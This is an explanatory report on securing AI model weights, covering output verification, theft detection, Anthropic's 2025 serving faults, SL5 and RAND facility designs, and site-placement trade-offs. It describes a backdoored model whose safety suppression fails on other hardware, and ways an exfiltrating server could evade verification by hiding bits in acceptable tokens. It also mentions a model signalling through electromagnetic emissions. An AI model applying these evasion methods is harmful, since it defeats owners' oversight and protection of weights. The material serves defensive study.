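CertiK traced the difference to extremely small numbers. When both machines doubled 4,096 values of plus or minus 2⁻¹³⁰, the A100 got every answer right, while the Mac returned zero every time. CertiK had trained the model to request the command, then trained part of it to suppress the request. That suppression apparently relied on tiny values that the Mac turns into zero.

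This is a vendor's demonstration with a greeting and a harmless program, and few companies serve a frontier model from Macs. The attacker must also alter the weights before the owner signs them, which is much easier with an open model from a public website than with a lab's own checkpoint. But the two academic studies found the same kind of effect between data-centre chips. A hash checks only the stored numbers, and the model's answers also depend on how each chip and its software do the arithmetic. CertiK advises auditing a model on the hardware that will run it, which for a mixed fleet means repeating the safety tests on every kind of chip.

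## Checking from its outputs that the approved model is running

An owner can find faults that hashing the weights would miss by recomputing a sample of a server's answers on a trusted machine and comparing the results. The comparison can also expose a server that an intruder is using to smuggle out the weights inside its answers.

### Why honest machines disagree

A model gives every possible next token a score, and the serving software then picks a token partly at random, so two runs of the approved model on the same prompt can give different answers. They can differ even if the software always picks the top-scoring token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times this way on a large open Qwen model and got 80 different answers.

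The cause is the rounding described earlier, which varies with the type of chip and with how many other requests the machine is handling. One changed token then changes the text after it, because the model generates each token from the ones before it. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that even a correct computation may not match bit for bit, so a mismatch alone doesn't prove that a different model is running.

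Engineers can force the additions into a fixed order, which vLLM and SGLang now support. *LLM-42* (2026) argues that a fixed order leaves much of a GPU's parallel capacity unused. Its system generates text normally, checks it against a repeatable pass and redoes any tokens that differ. *EigenAI* depends on exact repeatability because it settles disputes about an answer by rerunning the model and looking for an identical result. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a fixed order makes results identical only if the hardware and software stay the same. A fleet with several kinds of chip still needs a check that tolerates small differences.

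### Replaying the same random choices

The randomness is easier to deal with because computers generate it from a starting number, called a seed. A checker with the same seed gets the same random numbers. In Token-DiFR, the main method in Karvonen and colleagues' paper, the checker calculates a total for each possible token:

total = model's score + temperature × random noise

Temperature controls how varied the answers are. The selected token is the one with the highest total. The checker then measures how far the total for the token the server sent falls below the highest.

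Suppose the temperature is 1, and the trusted machine scores "on" at 3.0 and "beside" at 2.0. If the seed adds 0.5 to "on" and 1.6 to "beside", the totals are 3.5 and 3.6, so the trusted machine picks "beside". If the server sent "on", the gap is only 0.1, which rounding could explain. If it sent "purple", with a total of −4.0, the gap would be 7.6, which rounding would almost never cause.

The checker feeds the prompt and the finished answer into the model together, and the model computes the scores at every position in one pass. An early mismatch therefore doesn't affect the comparison at later positions, and the machine processes text three to five times faster than it generates it.

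With a shared seed, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, the method detected a wrong seed almost perfectly after 100 tokens and weights rounded to four bits after 300. Detecting coarser rounding of the model's working memory took several thousand tokens. When the honest machines included different kinds of hardware, the standard test failed to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 even after 10,000 tokens.

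Mixed hardware makes checking harder because it widens the gaps that appear even when the approved model is running. The checker in these tests used an NVIDIA H200. Only one token in a thousand had a gap above 0.01 when another H200 had generated the text, but with text from an A100, one in a thousand had a gap above 4.02. A fleet owner can avoid much of this problem by keeping a trusted machine of each type, though that means guarding more copies of the weights.

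### A server that hides weights in its answers

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to theft. Like Brown and colleagues' work, it assumes that an attacker controls a serving machine and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, which an accomplice posing as a user collects.

Their defence works as follows:

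1. A gateway logs every request and answer, along with the model version and the seed.
2. A separate verification server picks a random sample and replays it.
3. For each token, the server estimates how likely an honest machine would have been to choose it with that seed, allowing for rounding. It flags tokens below a threshold.
4. Security staff investigate if flags build up around one user or machine.

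An attacker who wants to avoid flags can send information only at positions where the verifier would accept more than one token. A choice among N acceptable tokens carries at most log₂ N bits, so a choice among eight carries at most three. Adding up these maximums across the output limits how much the attacker can send without being flagged, whatever hiding technique they use.

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open Llama and Qwen models, with 3 to 30 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from real chats. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, they cut the information an attacker could send unnoticed to under 0.5% of the maximum, which would make a theft at least 200 times slower. The paper gives two conflicting figures for the share of honest tokens the test wrongly flags, under 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the list of contributions. A 500-token answer would contain about five false flags at 1%, while only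 about one such answer in twenty would contain any at 0.01%.

In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model through a service that sends out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. At that rate, the two-terabyte model used throughout these examples would take 400 days, but only 40 if the thief can compress it to a tenth of its size, as RAND advises owners to assume. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) estimates that a determined attacker could reduce the slowdown to about 100-fold, which would cut the 40 days to 20. The 200-fold figure is a comparison with the theoretical maximum, where a server can send any text at all. Simple filters already catch obvious gibberish, so the improvement over those filters is smaller.

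The scheme detects theft but does not prevent it. By the time a replay flags an answer, the answer has usually been sent, and the owner still has to isolate the machine or slow the user's traffic. Holding each answer until it passes the check would stop more theft, but the owner would have to check all traffic and users would wait longer.

The scheme also fails if the attacker can alter the log, control the seeds or predict which answers the owner will check. It does not protect against someone carrying the weights out on a drive. The verification server needs its own copy of the weights, which adds another place to steal them from. But that server only has to send out verdicts, so its egress limit can be far tighter than a serving machine's. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both this paper and *DiFR*. Rinberg and colleagues thank Jacob Lagerros for insights from implementing the scheme in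 real-world settings, but they do not name a company that uses it.

### How many answers to check

Suppose each of an imaginary fleet's 2,000 replicas gives 20,000 answers a day, and one replica goes wrong. If the owner checks a random fraction f of all answers and the replica gives m bad ones, the chance of checking at least one bad answer that day is

1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

| Bad answers from the replica | 0.01% of traffic checked | 0.1% checked | 1% checked |
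|---|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 | 86% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 200, or one in a hundred | 2% | 18% | 87% |

Checking 1% of traffic means replaying 400,000 answers a day. Because replaying is three to five times faster than generating, this would add only about 0.2–0.3% to the fleet's computing load.

The owner also has to tell bad answers from false alarms. Suppose the test catches every bad answer but wrongly flags 1% of good ones. With 1% of traffic checked, each replica gets 200 checks a day, so a healthy one gets about two false flags. The replica with 200 bad answers gets about four flags, but nearly 300 healthy replicas also get that many by chance. If the test wrongly flagged only one good answer in 10,000, on most days no healthy replica would get even two flags, while the bad one would average two. For a fault this rare, reducing false alarms is more useful than checking more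 traffic.

Continuous checking also gives a test many chances to raise a false alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a test that an owner can consult after every answer while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit. On four models, it quickly caught servers that ignored the assigned seed. Within 250 answers, it did not catch some attackers who knew the seed and sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token.

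That rate is too slow for terabytes of weights but fast enough for small secrets. At 0.03 bits per token, a typical 256-bit encryption key would fit in about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each. Someone who already had the encrypted weight files could then decrypt them, which is another reason for serving machines to erase the key after loading the weights.

### What other checks need from the provider

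Token-DiFR requires the weights, the provider's sampling code and control of the seed. A model owner has all of these on its own machines. On a partner's cloud it may have only the weights, but it can still test the service by buying answers at temperature zero, where there is no random choice to reproduce. Anthropic could do this on Bedrock, whose machines it cannot access. A dishonest operator might run the right model only for requests that look like tests, so this method is better at detecting mistakes than at detecting cheating.

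Karvonen and colleagues tried the method on five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B, with 2,000 prompts each. Groq's answers were close to those of the original 16-bit model, and SiliconFlow's fitted the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three companies' answers differed more. Two of them used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score therefore shows that a company's setup differs, but not that the company is cheating.

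A provider can also record fingerprints of the model's internal values as it runs. *TOPLOC* (2025) does this in 258 bytes per 32 tokens, and a checker compares them with the values it computes for the same text. In its own tests, TOPLOC detected every changed model, prompt or numeric precision without a false alarm. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) used it on untrusted machines that generated training text, with random checks and penalties for failing. Karvonen and colleagues say TOPLOC's single threshold misses small changes such as rounding. Their method, Activation-DiFR, could detect four-bit weights from two tokens and needed 25–75% less data than TOPLOC. But both methods show only that the text fits the model's internal values. A compromised server could alter its answers and still supply matching fingerprints, so neither method would stop the thief that Rinberg and colleagues describe.

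Statistical tests can be run without the provider's help. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares a set of answers from a service with a set from a trusted copy to test whether both could have come from the same model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three unofficial resellers of commercial models. One reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" gave answers that differed statistically from the official ones on two benchmarks. Passing the test does not prove that a service is running the approved model, since the test covers only the sampled questions. It also compares only the overall pattern of answers, which leaves an attacker much more freedom than a fixed-seed check does.

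Customers of a closed model don't have its weights, so they can't check an answer by rerunning the model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that the provider publish a hash of the model and commit to the scores behind each answer, which takes about a kilobyte of storage per token. An auditor poses as a customer, then reveals itself and demands proof for an answer it has already received.

Cryptographic proofs of the whole calculation give the strongest guarantee. Karvonen and colleagues judged them impractical in 2025, when one system took about 44 minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. *Sable* (2026) is a newer design that covers the choice of tokens as well as the model's arithmetic. It rejects a proof made with the wrong weights before the compute-intensive checks begin.

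| Method | What the checker needs | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Weights, sampling code and seed | Share the sampling code and seed, except at temperature zero |
| Activation-DiFR, TOPLOC | Weights | Record and send fingerprints |
| Model Equality Testing | Answers from a trusted copy | Nothing |
| IMMACULATE | The model's published hash | Log scores and supply proofs |
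| Sable | A commitment to the weights | Generate a proof |

### Three faults in Claude's fleet

In August and September 2025, three faults degraded Claude's answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that the company was serving Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's TPUs.

| Fault | Hardware | What went wrong | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|---|
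| Misrouting, from August 5 | Not named | Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer prompts | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output, from August 25 | TPUs | A wrong setting favoured tokens that should have been rare, such as Thai characters in English answers | Not given |
| Compiler bug, from August 25 | TPUs | The software sometimes dropped the likeliest token | Not given |

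On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed its traffic made the misrouting much worse. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, and follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Misrouting affected few requests on other clouds, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Neither TPU fault affected third-party platforms.

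Anthropic fixed the routing logic on September 4, a month after the fault began. Its standard evaluations had missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Overlapping faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so users' complaints seemed contradictory. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. The compiler bug also appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated factors, such as whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the status page for the incident, credits users' detailed reports with helping to isolate the faults.

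Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the weights were wrong, so hashing them would probably have found none of the faults. Replaying answers with their seeds looks much more promising for the two TPU faults, since both produced tokens that a correct machine would rarely choose. Karvonen and colleagues, who cite the incident, simulated a milder bug that picked 1% of tokens at random from the model's top few. They caught it easily on Llama, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B, detecting the hardest version took 10,000 tokens, or about 20 long answers, and a scoring rule that gave more weight to rare, large gaps.

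The trusted machine would have needed different software, though, because a TPU with the same compiler might have repeated the mistake and passed the answer. A replay on matching hardware can detect smaller differences but is more likely to share the original machine's faults, so a careful owner might use both matching and different hardware. TOPLOC would probably have missed the compiler bug, because it arose after the model had calculated the internal values that TOPLOC checks.

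It is harder to judge whether these checks would have caught the misrouting. With 0.8% of requests affected, about 570 random checks would have had a 99% chance of including one of them. But the replay would have had to use the settings the request should have had, because copying the settings of the server that answered would have reproduced the fault. A statistical test on all the traffic might have missed such a small share of bad answers, and would have worked better on each group of servers separately.

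Automatic replays could also have eased the privacy problem, because software can count mismatches without an engineer reading the conversations. But the company must keep prompts and answers long enough to check them, which some customers may not allow.

In response, Anthropic added more sensitive evaluations, which it now runs continuously on production systems, and a test for unexpected characters before each deployment. It also replaced the faulty approximate calculation with an exact one that is slightly slower. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes an online commenter, Mike Hearn, who criticised the apparent lack of automated tests for individual pieces of code. When users complained about Claude Code again in spring 2026, Anthropic traced the problems to three product changes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code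 quality reports* says the company could "immediately confirm" that the systems running the model were unaffected, but does not say which checks it used.

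## Two proposals to keep weights in a few isolated facilities

Hashing weights and replaying answers help an owner who has copies in many places. Two designs from 2026 instead keep the weights in a few isolated facilities. In March, the SL5 Task Force released a draft standard for developing and using the most capable models inside a company. In August, RAND released a design for data centres that only run finished models.

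### The SL5 draft's two layers

Thiergart and colleagues designed the measures in their draft to withstand an operation comparable to 1,000 experts, years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion. They intend the draft mainly for a laboratory close to automating AI research. They expect the best models to be worth more to such a laboratory for its own research than for sale to customers.

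The draft therefore bans all connections to outside networks. Employees can use a model from approved offices, but customers can't reach it. A laboratory that followed the draft would have to keep another copy somewhere less protected to sell access to the same model, and a thief would target that copy.

The design has an outer network, where researchers work, and inner areas called Weight Enclaves, which hold the weights. The outer network can span several cities. Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. "Air-gapped" here means the network has no link to anyone else's, although its data may travel over long-distance lines. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether such lines can be secured against a state attacker.

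Every program that reads the weights runs inside an enclave, whether it trains the model, serves it or studies its inner workings. Only tested and signed programs may run there, and nobody may write code interactively. Untested experiments, including those a model writes, run on confined machines in the outer network.

Even with signatures, an intruder who controls the host could leak data by running approved operations in an unapproved order. The draft suggests either having chip firmware accept operations only in an approved sequence or combining operations into larger units that engineers have checked. It leaves open whether either method is practical for training and serving.

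#### What may leave an enclave

Hardware caps the data leaving each enclave. The draft doesn't specify the cap. The earlier example, based on RAND's 2024 proposal, allowed 100 gigabytes a year for a two-terabyte model, or about 800 tokens a second. Greenblatt's estimate for GPT-4 works out to about 127,000 tokens a second, so a public service of that size would need about 160 times the allowance.

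Internal research needs much less outbound bandwidth because most of what a model writes can stay inside the facility. The draft suggests removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave. If only one token in twenty has to leave, the machines inside can generate 16,000 tokens a second. The strong model could also send out only the plan of an experiment, which weaker models on the outer network would carry out.

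Data too big for the cap travels on encrypted drives. A courier who delivers two terabytes in 12 hours moves data as fast as a steady connection of about 370 megabits per second, but none of it arrives until the end of the trip. That delay would be fine for delivering a new release to a second building, because replicas in different buildings don't need to exchange data. It is a serious problem for training one model across two buildings, because the machines normally exchange updates every few seconds. For one kind of training, the draft suggests exchanging updates by drive once a day, but it calls the idea speculative.

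#### The buildings

The draft borrows its building rules from the ones US intelligence agencies use for rooms that hold their most sensitive secrets.

| Measure | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Unbroken walls, floor and ceiling, and no windows unless safety codes require them | Prevents entry and eavesdropping |
| Interlocking double doors | Stops anyone slipping in behind an authorized person |
| Radio shielding and separate power conditioning | Stops equipment leaking signals through the air or the power line |
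| Racks that cut radio signals to a ten-billionth of their power | Adds a second barrier inside the shielded room |
| No wireless devices, cameras or microphones | Removes other ways to send or record data |
| Hardened, alarmed conduit for enclave traffic leaving the protected area | Reveals attempts to tap the cables |

The shielded racks also guard against a model that tries to communicate by varying its electromagnetic emissions. The company's own security chief or site manager would certify each building. The draft raises the question of how much this certification is worth compared with government accreditation.

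Physical barriers don't protect against hardware that was compromised before it arrived, so the draft calls for inspecting and testing hardware before use. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the American policy institute IAPS, recommends that the US government map data centres' supply chains and discourage buying components from China.

#### Whether it can be ready in time

Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Their draft concentrates on buildings, chips and staff because these take years to prepare. They cite OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028, a date that leaves almost no margin. The SL5 Task Force's web page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, says that on the current path SL5 will probably arrive after AI can automate AI research.

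Official guidance is at an earlier stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a first public draft from July, identifies gaps and gives basic recommendations. NIST (2026) also had Thiergart present the SL5 standard at its workshop on the subject, which suggests interest but is not an endorsement.

A company may have no commercial reason to pay for this much security. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts, recommends public investment in protections that companies can't justify alone. Some of the researchers who wrote it work for Irregular, which sells security services to laboratories and could gain from such spending. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) goes further and argues that securing the laboratories is the government's responsibility,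 not a private business decision.

### RAND's secure inference data centres

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models. The design divides each facility into partitions, joins them with one-way links, and uses formally verified protocols for messages between them. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a component does what its specification says. This is easier when a component does very little, and RAND wants to include only the features the facility needs.

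#### What a one-way link guarantees

RAND's one-way links are data diodes, like those that can carry files into classified systems. An administrator can also set a firewall to pass data only one way, but *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026) points out that an attacker who exploits a flaw in the firewall's software can change its rules.

The paper draws on two classic security models. Under the Bell–LaPadula model, if no information can leave a system, its secrets are safe even after an attacker takes it over. Under the Biba model, less trusted systems can't corrupt a system that receives nothing from them. An inference facility can't fully provide either guarantee, because it has to receive requests and send answers.

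Diodes still limit the routes an attacker can use. Here is one way RAND's components could handle a request, though its detailed design may differ:

1. A user sends a question to an intake partition, which has no access to the weights. It checks the message's length and format.
2. A diode carries the question to the partition that holds the model. Nothing can come back along this link, not even a confirmation that the question arrived.
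3. Fixed software runs the model and produces an answer.
4. A second diode carries the answer to an output partition, which checks its format and counts its bytes against an outgoing limit.
5. The output partition sends the answer to the user.

Someone who takes over the intake partition can send malicious questions inward but can't pull the weights out through the same path. However, if one of those questions exploits a flaw in the serving software, the attacker could hide pieces of the weights in answers. The second diode would let these answers out because it controls only which way data flows. Formal proofs don't help unless they cover the content of the answers, which is much harder to specify than their format.

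The limit on outgoing data therefore has to be the main defense against this attack. At 100 gigabytes a year and two kilobytes per answer, the facility could send about 137,000 answers a day, enough for 10,000 analysts to ask 13 questions each. At that rate, copying the model would take a thief twenty years, or two years with compression. The thief would also need an accomplice among the users to collect the answers, and an agency knows who its users are.

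#### The limits RAND states

RAND says that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

Fixed software gives an attacker fewer opportunities but makes flaws slower to fix. It could also delay a new model that needs different serving software. Restricting physical access may be less expensive than it sounds. If 5% of the machines failed each year and technicians visited once a year, the owner could install about 5% more machines and leave broken ones in place until the next visit.

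RAND says owners could build such facilities today with proven technology, and urges them to start detailed designs and prototypes. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, and Thiergart and colleagues say current AI chips still fall short of their requirements. RAND may be relying on the building and the partitions for protection that the SL5 draft assigns to the chip. RAND's claim that the facilities "can be implemented today" is a prediction until someone builds a prototype and skilled attackers test it.

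#### A related talk

In March, Steve Comer of RAND and the consultant William Young gave a talk on securing an AI data centre against a state. The decisions in their slides, Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, closely resemble RAND's August design:

| Topic | Comer and Young, March | RAND, August |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Intermittent, tolerates delay | Not specified in the summary |
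| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking | Fixed software, limited connectivity |
| Design | Custom, for one purpose | Purpose-built, minimal features |
| Materials and people | Restricted inputs, few people on site | Restricted physical access |

The talk probably describes an earlier stage of the same project, though the slides don't name the report. Comer and Young's method starts from the losses an owner can't accept and removes whatever the facility doesn't need. They see limited promise in the usual approach of adding controls to a general-purpose data centre.

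The choice of intermittent service is hard to reconcile with RAND's recommendation for emergency response, because a dispatcher in a flood can't wait an hour for an answer, as an analyst may be able to do for a study of satellite images. Either the design changed between March and August, or RAND has slower emergency work in mind, such as planning evacuation routes in advance.

### What distance adds

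A public service could borrow parts of these designs without cutting itself off, by serving the whole world from a few well-guarded sites. The obvious objection is that distant users would wait longer. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre in optical fibre, so a site 10,000 kilometres away adds

2 × 10,000 × 5 microseconds = 100 milliseconds

to a request and its answer. Real cables don't run straight and network equipment adds some delay, so the true figure might be 150 milliseconds or more. Opening a new encrypted connection usually takes two further round trips, which a service can avoid by keeping connections open.

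How much 100 milliseconds matters depends on how long the model takes anyway. Those times vary with the model, the length of the prompt and the load, so the starting times below are assumptions:

| Use | Time with a nearby site | Added by distance | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, until the first words appear | 1 second | 0.1 seconds | 10% |
| Answer after long reasoning | 30 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 0.3% |
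| Spoken reply | 0.5 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 20% |
| Agent making 200 calls of 5 seconds each | 1,000 seconds | 20 seconds | 2% |

In chat, the extra distance delays only the start of the answer, which then streams at its normal speed. An agent waits at every step if its tools are near the user and the model is far away. The delay is most disruptive in voice conversations, because people usually leave gaps of only about a fifth of a second between turns. A small local model could handle the conversation and call the distant one for hard questions.

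Cloud companies already send requests to distant regions when nearby ones are busy, which suggests that many customers tolerate the delay. For most uses, then, distance from users is a weak argument against keeping weights in only a few facilities.

### Capacity, outages and borders

Finding enough machines in one place is harder. An eight-chip server draws roughly 15 kilowatts, so the imaginary fleet's 2,000 replicas would need about 30 megawatts before cooling, which one large data centre could supply. Real fleets are probably much bigger. Anthropic's Jason Clinton mentioned tens of thousands of servers in 2024, and 30,000 of this kind would need 450 megawatts. An owner who wanted them in specially hardened buildings would have to wait for construction and power. The capacity it already rents is in other companies' ordinary buildings.

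Fewer sites also need more spare machines. If a service must survive the loss of any one site, the remaining sites have to carry the full load. The table combines this with the earlier probability model, with a yearly risk of 1% at each site and a shared risk of 5%:

| Sites | Replicas needed for a load of 2,000 | Yearly risk of theft |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 6.9% |
| 3 | 3,000 | 7.8% |
| 5 | 2,500 | 9.7% |
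| 10 | About 2,220 | 14.1% |

Going from ten sites to three nearly halves the risk but takes about 35% more replicas. Better protection could reduce the risk far more. If hardening cut the risk at each site to 0.1% and the shared risk to 1%, the yearly risk would be 1.3% with three sites and 2.0% with ten, so the number of sites would hardly matter. The best reason to have only a few is that an owner can't afford to harden many.

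Keeping weights in a few large sites also makes those sites attractive military targets. A service with only three sites might not survive an attack like the Iranian one that damaged three Amazon data centres. A commentary on Defense.info argues that commercial work becomes harder to protect when it shares a facility with military work. It also reports that grid operators warn the power system was not built to absorb the sudden loss of one massive facility.

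Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, warns that in a shared data centre, a Chinese company could rent the server next door. The owner of the weights could avoid this by renting whole buildings, even if it used ten.

Rules about where data may go could be the biggest obstacle, because faster networks don't help with them. If American, European and Asian customers each required processing in their own region, three sites would be enough only until one failed. To survive a failure without sending data out of the region, each region would need two sites, each able to carry its full load. The fleet would then have six sites and 4,000 replicas, which would mean paying for twice as many machines and losing much of the security benefit of concentration. Brookings suggests deciding which assets and workloads may go to which countries, and on what conditions, rather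 than whether AI infrastructure should be abroad at all.

### Placing models by capability

An owner could apply that idea by keeping its most capable models at a few hardened sites and deploying weaker ones widely. The SL5 draft would similarly keep a laboratory's lower-risk models outside the enclaves.

Suppose a fifth of the imaginary fleet's load needs the strongest model. Three hardened sites could serve that load with 600 replicas, including enough spare capacity to lose one site, instead of the 3,000 needed to serve everything. The other sites could handle simple requests, voice traffic and customers with strict location rules. As long as the two groups of sites shared no administrators, keys or control plane, a thief who broke into an ordinary site would get only a weaker model.

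This arrangement only works if the models have different weights. If Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, as the blog post on Anthropic's risk report says, Anthropic could not protect Mythos by isolating it while serving Fable everywhere. A company would have to train a separate, weaker model for wide release or remove the dangerous abilities from the weights, though a thief might be able to train those abilities back in.

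The owner could also lose a lot of revenue. Customers often pay for the best model, and a bank that must keep its data in Europe may not accept a weaker one. The owner could add a hardened European site, but each such site gives attackers another place to steal the strongest model from.

Stealing the weaker model may also bring a thief closer to the stronger one, because companies often distil their smaller models from larger ones and models from the same developer may share methods. Keeping the strongest weights in isolated facilities doesn't stop an employee from explaining how the company trained them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, warn that protecting such methods against highly capable states could require isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

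Gekker and colleagues list a tamper-resistant hardware module that guards the weights as a possible alternative, and they rank its development eighth among their most important priorities. If the module worked against an attacker with physical access, an owner could put strong models in ordinary buildings with less risk, but would still need to limit what information leaves in the models' answers.

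The owner also needs a rule for when a model may leave the hardened sites. A simple rule would let it leave once a stronger model replaces it, but the older model may still be able to help someone build a weapon. Waiting until anyone can download an equally capable model is safer, because a thief would then gain little. But customers elsewhere could wait months or years for the model.
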